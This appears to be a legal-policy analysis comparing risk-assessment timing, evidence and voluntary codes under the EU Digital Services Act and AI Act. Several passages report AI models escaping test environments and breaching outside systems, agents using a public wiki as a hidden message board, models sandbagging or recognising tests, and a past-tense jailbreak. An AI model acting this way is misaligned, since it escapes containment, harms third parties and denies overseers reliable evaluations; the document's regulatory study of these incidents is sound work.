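*Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (European Parliament and Council, 2022) says that a very large platform must assess its risks within four months of being notified of its designation, at least once a year after that, and before it deploys functions "likely to have a critical impact" on those risks. The Commission can't designate a service until it has about 45 million users, so the first assessment always concerns a service that people already use. Facebook had been open to the general public for almost 17 years when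 its first assessment fell due in August 2023. ChatGPT's will fall due about 15 months after its search function passed the user threshold. A provider that assesses a mature service can measure harm instead of predicting it. But by then the service's users, advertisers and revenue depend on the existing design, which makes it harder to change.

The yearly assessments also mostly describe a service as it already operates. Only the rule on new functions requires the provider to assess a change in advance, and PPC Land writes that this rule turns a product launch into a "regulatory event". The provider can launch without the Commission's approval once it has finished the assessment and adopted suitable mitigation measures.

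The DSA does not define "critical impact", so the provider makes the first judgement. In its answers to questions about audit reports, the European Commission mentions new functions likely to have "an impact" on the risks, without the word "critical". That would cover many more launches, but the wording of Article 34 prevails. The rule also refers to risks the provider has already identified, and a provider that has overlooked a risk is unlikely to notice that a new function makes it worse.

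TikTok launched TikTok Lite in France and Spain with a programme that rewarded users for tasks such as watching videos. The Commission opened proceedings on 22 April 2024 because TikTok had not assessed the risks before the launch, including addictive behaviour (Jóźwiak, 2024, *The wait is (almost) over! First risk assessment and audit reports*). TikTok agreed to withdraw the programme from the EU and never launch a similar one there, and the Commission made those promises binding.

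The case shows that the Commission can enforce the rule quickly once it notices a launch. But the programme had already reached users, and because the case ended with commitments, the Commission never had to decide what "critical" means. Of the seven proceedings that Jóźwiak lists up to November 2024, this was the only one about a launch without a prior assessment. The Commission is now examining the same issue with Grok on X, again after the harm occurred.

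### The calendar for models

The AI Act gives providers two weeks to notify the European Commission of a model with high-impact capabilities. Under the Commission's *Article 52*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, the two weeks can start on the day the provider knows that the model will have these capabilities. That may be before training begins, so the Commission can learn of a model months before the public can use it.

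Article 55 gives no dates for assessing risks, so the AI Code adds them. According to Samwald and colleagues, a signatory must:

1. confirm its Framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before release, then give the AI Office access within five business days;
2. run lighter tests throughout the model's life at "trigger points" that it chooses, such as an amount of training computation or a stage of development;
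3. complete a full assessment before placing the model on the market;
4. give the AI Office the Model Report by the time it does so.

The lighter tests can be automated and need not meet the Code's standards for full evaluations. If they reveal a problem, the signatory must examine the risk more broadly or deeply, or carry out a full assessment early. The AI Office can accept a Model Report up to 15 business days late from a signatory acting in good faith, as long as an interim version already explains why the risks are acceptable.

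After release, the signatory must reassess the model and update the report if it has reason to believe that its justification no longer holds. The Code's examples include further training, access to new tools, more computation for answering questions, and a serious incident or near miss involving a similar model. If the signatory deliberately changes the model in such a way, it must finish the reassessment and update before making the new version available. If the cause is outside its control, such as a new use by downstream providers, it need only act within "a reasonable amount of time".

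Signatories must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months. They can skip an update in three situations:

- nothing has changed in what the model can do, how it tends to behave or what it has access to;
- a more capable model will follow in less than a month;
- the model meets the Code's test for being as safe as, or safer than, a model already assessed.

Signatories must also review the Framework itself every 12 months, or sooner if they have reason to doubt that it is adequate. Companies outside the Code have no fixed interval for assessments or reviews.

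### The same year under both laws

Suppose the Commission notifies a social network's provider of its designation on 1 September 2026. The provider's first assessment is due on 1 January 2027. On that day, a company that has signed the AI Code starts training a model and decides to use an amount of computation above the threshold. It releases the model on 1 July and upgrades it twice before the end of the year.

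| Date | Social network | Model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | First assessment due | Training starts |
| 15 January | No deadline | Last day to notify the Commission |
| 12 February | No deadline | Last day to confirm the Framework, if the company notified on 15 January |
| 1 March | New recommender system, which the provider considers not critical | Lighter tests at a trigger point |
| 1 July | No deadline | Release, with a full assessment finished and the Model Report sent |
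| 1 September | Rewards programme, which the provider considers critical and assesses first | Upgrade with new tools, after a full assessment and report update |
| 15 November | No deadline | Upgrade with further training, after a full assessment and report update |
| 1 January 2028 | Yearly assessment due | No update due, because the last was in November |

Each provider must complete three full assessments. The model's provider completes each one before the public can use the version it describes, but the social network's provider completes only the rewards programme's assessment before launch. The new recommender system operates for 306 days before the next assessment is due. If the provider had decided that the rewards programme was not critical either, the programme's assessment could have waited 122 days.

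For the model, the gap is zero days only if the company accepts that both upgrades materially change it. If the company treats the November upgrade as minor, it can wait for the next six-monthly update, due on 1 March 2028, six months after the September report and 107 days after the upgrade. The six-month rule therefore halves the longest wait allowed under the DSA, but only for a signatory's most capable models. A small change to an older model might never lead to a new report.

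Users may also get an upgrade before the AI Office sees the assessment of it. A signatory must finish its updated report before making the change available, but then has five business days, and possibly 15 more, to give the Office access to the report. Like the DSA, the Code lets the company proceed without waiting for the regulator's answer.

### Deadlines for serious incidents

If a serious incident happens between assessments, a signatory of the AI Code has between two and 15 days to send an initial report, depending on the harm. The five-day limit for serious cybersecurity breaches also covers theft of the model and the model copying itself out of the company's control. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to start the period. The initial report covers what happened, who suffered harm and how the signatory is responding. The root cause analysis can follow. The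 signatory must send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. For example, if a company discovered a breach on 1 September and resolved it on 15 October, it would have to send an initial report by 6 September, an update by 4 October and a final report by 14 December.

Outsiders can rarely tell whether a company reported an incident on time, because they do not know when it became aware of the incident or when it submitted the report. On 5 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. Two days later the Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report. According to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), a Commission spokesman would not say when the report had arrived, although OpenAI's leaders had reportedly known of the incident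 for weeks.

### Models that are still under test

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped their test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. OpenAI reported that a research model meant only for internal use had the broadest confirmed role in the incident (Andrš, *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, 2026). On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its Claude models had breached real organisations during cybersecurity tests (Help Net Security, *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU*, 2026).

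The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models already applied, although the Commission could not yet enforce them. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating both companies, and that the incidents raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from testing.

The case for a narrow reading rests on the Act's definitions. Article 3(63)'s definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. The Act defines a model's provider as a company that places it on the market. Article 2(8) also exempts research, testing and development from the Act before a model is placed on the market or put into service. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide by an association of privacy professionals, concludes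 that the Act regulates only models on the EU market.

Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, applies these definitions to the July incident. It argues that the internal research model falls outside them because OpenAI never intended to release it, but concedes that there is room for interpretation. It blames the legislature for having a finished product in mind, when companies now build most advanced models by training existing ones further.

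The wide reading starts from how companies use models internally. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, argues that AI companies usually build an internal model into a system with tools and permissions before their staff use it. Under recital 97, a provider that integrates its own model into a system it puts into service should be treated as having placed the model on the market. The Act's definition of putting a system into service includes supplying it for the company's own use. Andrš likewise warns companies not to assume that a model they keep in-house is out of scope.

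Recital 97 also supports this reading. It exempts models that a provider uses purely for internal processes, but only if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. These conditions would serve little purpose if all internal use were already exempt. A company that relies on an unreleased model to run or improve a product sold in the EU could therefore have duties for that model.

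The wide reading also has limits. A company's own use counts as putting a system into service only if it is in the EU, and most leading developers do their internal work in the United States. Apollo Research accepts that Article 2(6) exempts models developed solely for scientific research. It also reads Article 2(8) as excluding training and experiments before any deployment, internal or external. A company could therefore argue that, even on this reading, an incident during early testing is outside the Act.

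Article 2(8) does not exclude "testing in real world conditions" from the Act, according to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act. A model's escape onto other companies' systems is a failed laboratory test and does not count as such testing, which the Act defines as a planned trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, to collect data on whether the system complies with the Act.

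The duties in Chapter V offer better support for covering some models before release. Article 52 requires a provider to notify as soon as it knows that a model will have high-impact capabilities, and Article 55 covers risks from development. It makes sense to apply both before release to a model the provider intends to release, since the provider must be able to show at release that it assessed the risks during development. For a model that will never leave the company, the narrow reading is stronger unless the model supports a product in the way recital 97 describes.

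The difference matters for incident reports. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, consider the July incident reportable under the Act but warn that future ones may not be. They note that OpenAI disclosed it to both the AI Office and the public. On the narrow reading, a company whose unreleased model caused a similar breach on its own would not be legally required to tell the Office.

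The AI Code goes further for signatories, which include OpenAI and Anthropic. They commit to managing risk during development, "before and after" release, to proceeding with development only if the risks are acceptable, and to reporting incidents throughout a model's life. But a voluntary code cannot widen the Act's scope. If the Act does not cover a model, the Commission would struggle to fine a signatory for ignoring the Code while testing that model.

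### Release as the starting point

The DSA's main timing weakness is that a provider can launch a change and assess it up to a year later. The AI Code largely fixes this. Signatories must assess every new systemic-risk model before release, whether or not the launch is "critical". They still decide which upgrades are material, much as platforms decide which functions are critical. However, the Code lists likely triggers, and a wrong decision about one of their most capable models should become apparent within about six months.

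That interval may still be too long for AI agents. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the AI Act assumes a model's risks stay fairly stable after deployment. Agents can adapt their behaviour over long sequences of actions, so regulators that check only intermittently may not intervene in time. The July incident lasted a few days, whereas even the Code's fastest route, the two-day incident report, starts only once the company is aware of the harm.

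The AI Act ties many of a company's duties to a model's release, which creates a weakness that the DSA largely avoids. An untested recommender system can do little harm to society until the platform's users see it, but a capable model can cause harm during a test or while only the company's own staff use it. A company could also postpone many of its duties by keeping its most dangerous model in-house. That model might then help to develop the next one, so Andrš considers the question especially important as companies automate more of their research.

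Some American states have begun to regulate earlier stages. According to Huxiu, California counts the computation used in retraining, and under a law that Illinois passed in July 2026, development is a trigger. Both states, however, attach their main disclosure duties to deployment. In the EU, the Commission could use its guidelines to explain when internal use counts as placing a model on the market. But the legislature would have to amend the Act to cover early training and testing that Article 2(8) excludes.

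## Gathering evidence for a systemic risk claim

The provider of a very large platform can look for harm that is already visible and ask whether the platform's design or use contributes to it. The provider of a general-purpose model may have to assess a harm that has never happened, such as an attack with a biological weapon built with the model's help. In that case, the provider must show what the model can do and then argue what harm could follow.

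Platform providers and model providers can gather different evidence of systemic risk, but the two laws describe that risk in similar terms. Article 34 of the DSA covers "actual or foreseeable" negative effects, and the AI Act's definition covers "actual or reasonably foreseeable" ones. Both kinds of provider must therefore consider harm that has already occurred as well as harm that is foreseeable. Neither law sets a standard of proof.

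### What a platform can measure

Platforms commonly measure prevalence, the share of views that go to content breaking the law or the platform's rules. They draw a random sample of views, and reviewers label the content. Suppose the reviewers check 10,000 views and find five of illegal hate speech. The estimate is 0.05%, or 500,000 views a day on a service with a billion daily views. With so few cases in the sample, the true number could plausibly be from about 160,000 to 1.2 million. The estimate also depends on what the reviewers count as hate speech and how well they know the language.

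Complaints can reveal problems that a sample would miss, such as a campaign of harassment against one person. But the number of complaints also depends on how easy the form is to find and whether victims know that the content exists. Few people will complain that an app has slowly made them more anxious.

Neither kind of evidence shows that the platform contributed to the harm. If the teenagers who use an app most are also the unhappiest, the app may be making them unhappy, unhappy teenagers may be using it more, or trouble at home may explain both. Recommender systems make the cause harder to identify because they respond to each user, so a feed full of angry posts could cause someone's anger or result from it.

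A provider can test how its feed affects users by changing it for a random group and comparing them with everyone else. This comparison misses effects that reach both groups. For example, if a recommender system rewards outrage, politicians may campaign more aggressively and newspapers may write angrier headlines, which would affect users in both groups.

Effects on fundamental rights are even harder to measure. Sekwenz, Winkler and colleagues (2026), in *Click, Branch, Audit*, argue that the DSA leaves open which indicators can credibly show an effect on a right. Whether a platform has violated a right is normally a yes-or-no legal question, but interference with a right varies in degree. They therefore propose that providers examine each part of a platform separately and record how serious an interference is, how long it lasts, whether it can be reversed and whether it is justified. Suspending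 a candidate's account for a whole campaign, for example, interferes with free expression far more seriously than hiding her posts for an hour. The method makes a provider's reasoning easier to check, but it does not supply the missing measurements. The researchers have tried it in expert workshops with invented users, not on a platform's own data.

### An experiment on X's feed

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues tested whether hostile political posts make people colder towards supporters of the other party. *Science* published the study in November 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*.

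Volunteers installed a browser extension that intercepted the "For You" feed on X's website. A language model then scored each political post for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between parties. The researchers targeted posts that expressed at least four of the eight. These posts made up about a tenth of what participants normally saw.

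After three days without changes, the extension altered some participants' feeds for a week. In one experiment it pushed the hostile posts far down the feed, which cut exposure to them by 91%. In a parallel experiment it added more of them, which raised exposure by 23%. Each experiment had a randomly chosen control group that saw X's normal feed. The study ran in the United States in the summer before the 2024 presidential election, and 1,256 people, all Democrats or Republicans, completed it.

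Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). The day after the experiment, people who had seen fewer hostile posts were 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06). People who had seen more were 2.48 degrees colder than theirs (0.17 to 4.79). Piccardi and colleagues compare each change to about three years of growing partisan hostility in the United States. Hostile posts also made people angrier and sadder while they were scrolling, but this effect had disappeared by the final survey.

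For a risk assessment under Article 34, the experiment with fewer hostile posts is the more useful one because it compares X's actual feed with a feasible alternative. It therefore tests a possible mitigation measure as well as a cause. The researchers found no significant loss of engagement, which would make it harder for a provider to argue that the measure was disproportionate.

The experiment alone does not establish a systemic risk. Both intervals come close to zero, so the true effects could be very small. The researchers measured the effects after one week, among people with a fair amount of politics in their feeds, in a country with two main parties. They also did not establish that X's algorithm promotes hostile posts. They think it likely, because political posts attract more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts attracted no more engagement than moderate ones.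 An assessor would still have to argue that slightly colder feelings damage civic discourse in the EU.

Science Media Centre Spain (2025) says the result contradicts earlier studies of Facebook and Instagram, conducted with and funded by Meta, which found no such relationship. "Contradicts" is probably too strong, because those experiments replaced the algorithm with a chronological feed or changed how much people saw from sources that shared their politics. Neither change targets hostile posts directly, so both sets of results could be right. A provider could still cite whichever study suited it.

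### What a provider can learn by testing a model

Model providers rely on four main kinds of evidence.

Capability tests, or benchmarks, consist of tasks with known answers. In biology, for example, the model might have to find the mistake in a laboratory procedure. These tests are cheap to run and easy to repeat, but they measure what the model can do by itself, not what a person could do with it.

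In adversarial testing, a successful attack on a model's safeguards proves that a weakness exists, but a failed attack shows only that these testers did not find one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review with guidance from over 100 experts, cites research in which simply putting a harmful request into the past tense could defeat a model's training to refuse it.

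In an uplift trial, researchers give one random group access to the model and another group only the internet, then compare how well they perform a task.

The provider then needs risk modelling to connect these results to harm in society. In its simplest form, the expected harm from an attack is

number of attempts × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage from a success

Tests of the model mostly help estimate the second term. The other two depend on how many people want to carry out such an attack, whether they can obtain materials, and how well the authorities respond. The provider has little data on these factors. The AI Code requires signatories to estimate both the probability and the severity of harm, but they may express their estimates in words, scores or numbers.

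### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public uplift trial in a physical laboratory. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory in Massachusetts. They had to work out for themselves how to perform five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked with a harmless virus that researchers use to carry genes into cells.

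The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and another 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

The main outcome was whether participants completed a core sequence of three tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed it (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). The difference is not statistically significant, and two more successes in the AI group would have given that group the higher rate.

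Other measures favoured the AI group. In the cell task, 68.8% of participants succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, and those with AI finished about six days sooner. The researchers also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher success rate on 21 of them.

Because so few people completed the sequence, the researchers pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI access multiplies the chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42. Under the model, there is a 95% probability that the true multiplier lies between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95% credible interval). AI access could therefore have somewhat reduced people's chance of success or more than doubled it, although the probability that it helped is 85.5% under the model. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it deserves less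 weight than the main outcome they had registered in advance.

An assessor cannot simply apply the figure of 1.42 to each step of an attack. If three steps were independent, that would make completing all of them about 2.9 times as likely (1.42³), but Hong and colleagues estimate a factor of only 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35) for the three core tasks together. One likely reason is that a person skilled enough to complete one task is more likely to complete the next. A risk model that treated the steps as independent could therefore exaggerate the danger considerably.

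The trial supports the limited claim that, in summer 2025, access to leading models and four hours of training did not enable many novices to do this work, and that an average gain of more than about 2.6 times per task was unlikely. This is useful evidence against assuming that a model that answers expert questions can turn anyone into a capable virologist.

The researchers had planned the trial for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so it does not show that the models gave no help.

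Unlike real attackers, participants did not have to obtain materials or build a laboratory, which made their work easier. But they could not study at home, ask anyone for advice or continue beyond eight weeks, as a determined group could. Hong and colleagues warn against using the results as an estimate of the worst case.

The age of the models matters most for a provider writing a Model Report today. The participants used models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and GPT-5 was available only in the last weeks. The models often gave them incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong reagents. Hong and colleagues note that newer tools built for biology make significantly fewer errors in this work. A provider releasing a more capable model in late 2026 could reuse the trial's design but could not rely on its reassuring result.

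### Why test results can mislead

A test becomes less informative once models score well on it. When models did badly on questions about laboratory work, their scores were good evidence that they could not help with a weapon. Hong and colleagues point out that leading models now outperform experts on several such tests. A provider cannot use a high score to rule out the danger, though the score does not prove that the model is dangerous, as their own trial illustrates. The provider then needs slower and more expensive evidence, such as another trial, which may not be ready by the release date.

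Some tests never measured the ability they were meant to measure. Bengio and colleagues note that many benchmarks use multiple-choice questions, which a model can answer with shortcuts that would not work on a real task.

A model may also behave differently during a test. Bengio and colleagues report that models more commonly distinguished tests from real use and exploited loopholes in evaluations during 2025. In some experiments, models performed below their actual ability, which researchers call "sandbagging". Test results are therefore a less reliable guide to how a model behaves elsewhere. Repeating the test does not help, because the model may recognise it every time.

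Weak elicitation has a similar effect. Elicitation means drawing out what a model can do, for example by giving it better instructions, more attempts or suitable software, and testers who do it badly will underestimate the model. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture for the model to examine, although much of the work required judging things by eye. Yet people who used the models more, or uploaded more pictures, did no better at the cell task, so greater use alone may not be enough. The AI Code requires signatories to match the efforts of a realistic attacker and to reduce the chance that a model deceives its testers, but nobody can be sure that there is no better method.

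The last problem is the gap between tests and real use. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which researchers trained models to sound warmer and more empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores hardly changed. Gardhouse and colleagues describe a trial in which Anthropic had its model Claude run a vending machine business in the company's offices. An improved version did much better than the first, but when the same system moved to the offices of the Wall Street Journal, it gave away a games console, ordered live fish and lost over $1,000.

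*A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, published on the OECD's AI policy site, describes an emerging consensus among governments and experts that this gap needs to close. No single correction, such as adding a fixed margin to a provider's test scores, can close it, because the errors run in opposite directions. Benchmarks overstated how much models would help novices in the laboratory, whereas sandbagging and weak elicitation make models look less capable than they are.

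### Which claims are easier to assess

| | Platforms | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating a test | Difficult, because users, events and the algorithm keep changing | Easy, if the provider keeps the same version and settings |
| Evidence from real use | Plentiful, but mostly in the provider's hands | Limited before release, and uneven afterwards |
| Tests by outsiders | Difficult without the platform's cooperation | Possible for released models, not for internal ones |
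| Step that depends on judgement | Whether the platform caused the harm, and how much of it | Whether the capability will lead to harm |

The main advantage of testing models is control. Researchers can't rerun the summer of 2024 on X with a different feed, but they can give the same version of a model the same task a thousand times, change one word and see what happens.

Platforms are also harder for outsiders to study than released models. Piccardi and colleagues ran their experiment without X's cooperation, but their extension worked only in desktop browsers. They also lacked access to all of X's posts, so they had to take the additional hostile posts from other participants' feeds. The DSA gives researchers a right to request data, but a provider's own staff can run experiments that outsiders cannot. With a released model, outsiders can run many of the same tests as the provider. But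 Bengio and colleagues point out that leading companies have more capable models in-house and usually disclose little about their training data.

Platforms can test safeguards on real users, for example by reducing hostile posts for some of them and measuring the result within days. For safeguards against the worst harms from AI models, there is often no such result to measure. Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) therefore asked 76 experts to judge 27 measures in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*. Depending on the risk, between 70% and 86% agreed that assessing risks before deployment would be effective. These figures reflect informed opinion, and the experts had to assume that companies would carry out the measures well under competent regulators.

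How easy a risk is to assess also depends on the risk. Testers can check whether a model finds flaws in software, but it is much harder to test whether many models together will weaken trust in institutions. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 86 publications and concluded that systemic risks rarely have a single source and tend to build up over time. Testing one model before release is poorly suited to assessing such risks. Model providers have the same difficulty establishing causation for these risks as platform providers do, and they have less data.

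Bengio and colleagues are open about how much remains uncertain even for the risks that testers have studied most:

- Biological and chemical weapons: models can supply expert-level laboratory instructions, but it is difficult to assess how far the need for materials and equipment still holds attackers back.
- Cyberattacks: in one competition an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, but it is unclear whether attackers or defenders will benefit more.
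- Manipulation: in experiments, AI-generated content can change people's beliefs as effectively as human writing, but there is little sign so far of widespread use.
- Loss of control: models did not yet have the capabilities for it but were improving in relevant ones, such as working autonomously.

They used only evidence published before December 2025. OpenAI's models escaped their test environment in July 2026, so the assessment of loss of control in particular needs updating. They also conclude that developers cannot yet give the robust, quantified assurances often required of makers of other safety-critical products, in this case that a model will avoid a specific harmful behaviour.

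They call the result an "evidence dilemma". If governments act early, they may impose measures that do not work, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, the harm may come first. Providers face the same choice each time they release a model. In 2025 several developers could not rule out that their new models would help novices to make weapons, so they released them with additional safeguards. That is a sensible response when a test clearly fails to rule out a risk. Providers have no good test of this kind for discrimination or declining trust, and they could easily mistake the lack of a test for a lack of risk.

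## Using, refusing or leaving a code

Companies look to codes for some of the detail that the DSA and the AI Act leave out. Both kinds of code are voluntary. A platform that signs a DSA code takes on extra commitments that its auditor checks every year, so it can reduce its exposure by leaving. An AI developer that signs the AI Code gets a simpler way to show that it complies with the Act, and one that refuses can expect more questions from the Commission.

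### What a platform takes on when it signs

Article 45 of the DSA allows the Commission to invite very large platforms to draw up a code when a significant systemic risk affects several of them. Regulators, civil society groups and smaller companies may take part. The code can include commitments to take particular mitigation measures and to report regularly on the results.

The two existing codes on systemic risks, one on illegal hate speech and one on disinformation, began before the DSA, and the EU integrated them into it in 2025. According to *Soft Law, Hard Risks?* (2025), a policy brief from the Berlin think tank Interface, the Commission also started work on a code on age-appropriate design in 2023 but has published nothing about its progress since.

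Signing a code helps a platform because Article 35 of the DSA lists cooperation through codes as an example of a mitigation measure. Under recital 104, following a code may count as an appropriate measure against disinformation or harm to minors, but taking part does not by itself create a presumption that the platform complies with the DSA.

Under Recital 104, if a provider refuses the Commission's invitation to take part in a code "without proper explanations", the Commission may take the refusal into account when deciding whether the provider has infringed the DSA. Suppose a video platform declines to work with fact-checkers but can show, from its own tests, that user-written notes reduce the spread of false videos just as well. It has given an explanation, and the Commission would have to show that the platform's measures fall short of Article 35.

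Article 45 does not require platforms outside a code to demonstrate equivalent measures, although Interface writes that they must. Every very large platform must satisfy Article 35 whether or not it has signed a code, and a recital can't make refusal a separate offence.

The penalty for breaking a code is also indirect. If signatories systematically fail to keep their commitments, Article 45 lets the Commission and the European Board for Digital Services "invite" them to take action. Interface nevertheless considers the codes binding in practice, because the Commission could treat a broken commitment as a failure to mitigate risk under Article 35 and fine the platform for it. The Commission can do this only if the platform needed the measure to reduce the risk adequately. A platform that breaks a promise to do more than the law requires has not infringed Article 35, although its auditor can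 still report the broken promise.

### Does the AI Code create a presumption of conformity?

Articles 53 and 55 of the AI Act give the AI Code a more prominent role than any DSA code has. A provider may rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, a technical standard that a European standards body writes at the Commission's request. A provider that follows neither must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance".

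Lawyers and researchers disagree about what a signatory gains. Gardhouse and colleagues write that compliance with the Code provides a "presumption of conformity" with the Act. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a study of how outsiders could assess AI companies' safety practices, makes the same claim, as does the French law firm UGGC Avocats in its *AI Act*. Another law firm, DLA Piper (2025), disagrees, writing that signatories can use the Code to demonstrate compliance but get no legal presumption.

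DLA Piper is right that following a code does not give providers a presumption of conformity. In the consolidated text that Eduverse reproduces, providers "may rely on" codes to demonstrate compliance, while the next sentence grants the presumption to those who comply with harmonised standards. The legislature probably would not have used two expressions side by side if it had meant the same thing by both. The recital on codes, which Mishcon de Reya quotes, draws the same distinction. Under the Code's stated objectives, adherence is also not conclusive evidence of compliance.

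The difference would matter in a dispute. Suppose a signatory tests its model for cyber offence exactly as the Code requires, and an attacker later uses the model to shut down a hospital's computers. If following the Code created a presumption of conformity, the Commission would first have to rebut it. As the law stands, the Commission can argue directly that the tests did not satisfy Article 55. It must consider adherence to the Code as evidence, but can find that evidence insufficient.

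In ordinary supervision the difference is smaller. The Commission has announced that it will place more trust in signatories and focus on whether they keep their commitments. This may be why many people describe the benefit as a presumption. But the Commission's approach is an enforcement policy, which it could change without amending the Act.

Among the ways of showing compliance with the AI Act, a harmonised standard would give a provider the most protection, the Code gives less, and the provider's own method gives the least. No harmonised standard for general-purpose models appears to exist yet, so the Code is the best protection available. The DSA has no equivalent to a harmonised standard. Interface notes that even the technical standards that Article 44 encourages do not create a presumption of compliance.

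### The end of "general validity"

Under the 2024 version of the AI Act, the Commission could give a code "general validity within the Union" by approving it through an implementing act, a binding measure that it adopts with the involvement of a committee of national governments. The Act did not define that phrase. The most plausible reading is that the code would have become the only accepted way to show compliance, so all companies, including those that had refused to sign, would have had to follow it.

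Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 removed this power by replacing Article 56(6) of the AI Act with a version that no longer mentions approval or general validity. The Commission now assesses whether a code covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55, taking "utmost account" of the opinion of the AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives. It must publish that assessment and keep monitoring whether the code achieves its objectives. The regulation makes a matching change for codes on labelling AI-generated content.

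Older accounts of this point are therefore out of date, including Interface's statement that the AI Code may later become binding through an implementing act. The legislature does not seem to have explained the change. None of the reasons for the amending regulation set out in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* appears to concern it.

The amendment left some inconsistent wording in the Act. The 2024 recital that Mishcon de Reya quotes still refers to general validity, but a recital cannot give the Commission a power that the articles no longer contain. More awkwardly, Articles 53 and 55 still require providers who do not follow an "approved" code to show alternative means of compliance, although Article 56 no longer contains a procedure for approving one.

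Taken literally, this would mean that no code can count as approved and that even signatories must demonstrate alternative means, which would make the Code almost pointless. "Approved" must now mean that the Commission has assessed the code as adequate, as the Commission already read the term in its July 2025 guidelines. The AI Code meets this condition. According to CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission published its opinion on 1 August 2025 that the Code meets the requirements of Articles 53 and 55.

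The Commission keeps one power to impose its own rules. *Article 56*, a web page with the amended text, shows that the article's last paragraph still lets the Commission adopt common rules for Articles 53 and 55 if a code could not be finished by 2 August 2025 or if the AI Office finds the code inadequate. Neither condition is met today. The Commission must keep evaluating the Code, so it could perhaps decide later that the Code is inadequate and adopt common rules then, though a company might argue that the paragraph covers only the original assessment.

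The amendment makes refusing a code a safer long-term choice for a company. As long as an adequate code exists, the Commission cannot make a company follow it, and cannot replace the code with compulsory rules just because the company has refused it.

### A provider's choice

The AI Code has three chapters. The chapters on transparency and copyright concern the duties of all general-purpose model providers under Article 53, and the chapter on safety and security concerns Article 55. A provider of a systemic-risk model can sign all, some or none of the chapters.

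| | Sign all chapters | Sign some chapters | Sign nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation | Follows the Code's measures and forms | Follows the signed chapters and explains its own methods for the rest | Explains its own methods for every duty |
| Information requests | The Commission mainly checks whether the provider follows the Code | More requests likely about the duties in the unsigned chapters | More requests likely about all duties |
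| Fines | The Commission takes the provider's commitments into account | The same, for the signed chapters only | No credit for commitments under the Code |
| Duties under the Act | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |

The Act doesn't define "alternative adequate means". In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission suggested that a provider outside the Code could compare its own measures with the Code's and explain any gaps. A company that refuses the Code may therefore still have to measure itself against it. For example, if its safety policy has no capability tiers for cyberattacks, it would have to show what other method it uses to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards.

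Not signing could suit a company with an unusual approach to safety. The company can use methods that the drafters did not foresee, and it avoids the Code's explicit commitment to hold back a model whose risks are unacceptable. But it must persuade the Commission without knowing in advance what will be enough. Signing avoids that work, but the company must then follow measures that it might consider unnecessary.

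Partial signature has a weaker basis in the Act. Article 56(7) allows providers whose models present no systemic risk to commit only to the part of a code that covers Article 53. It does not mention systemic-risk providers that sign only the safety chapter. The Commission nevertheless accepts this. Its guidelines state that a provider who opts out of a chapter loses the benefits of the Code for that chapter, which implies that it keeps the benefits of the others. A court is unlikely to rule on this soon, because neither the companies nor the Commission has much reason to challenge it.

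All providers of general-purpose models must use the AI Office's template for the public summary of their training content, whether or not they sign the Code or its copyright chapter. Article 56 had envisaged that a code would cover how detailed this summary should be, but the AI Office wrote the template separately.

### Twitter's exit and the retreat from fact-checking

Platforms were signing and leaving codes before the AI Code existed. The industry adopted its first Code of Practice on Disinformation in 2018 and a stronger version in June 2022, with commitments on political advertising, fake accounts, fact-checking and data for researchers. Twitter was among the signatories.

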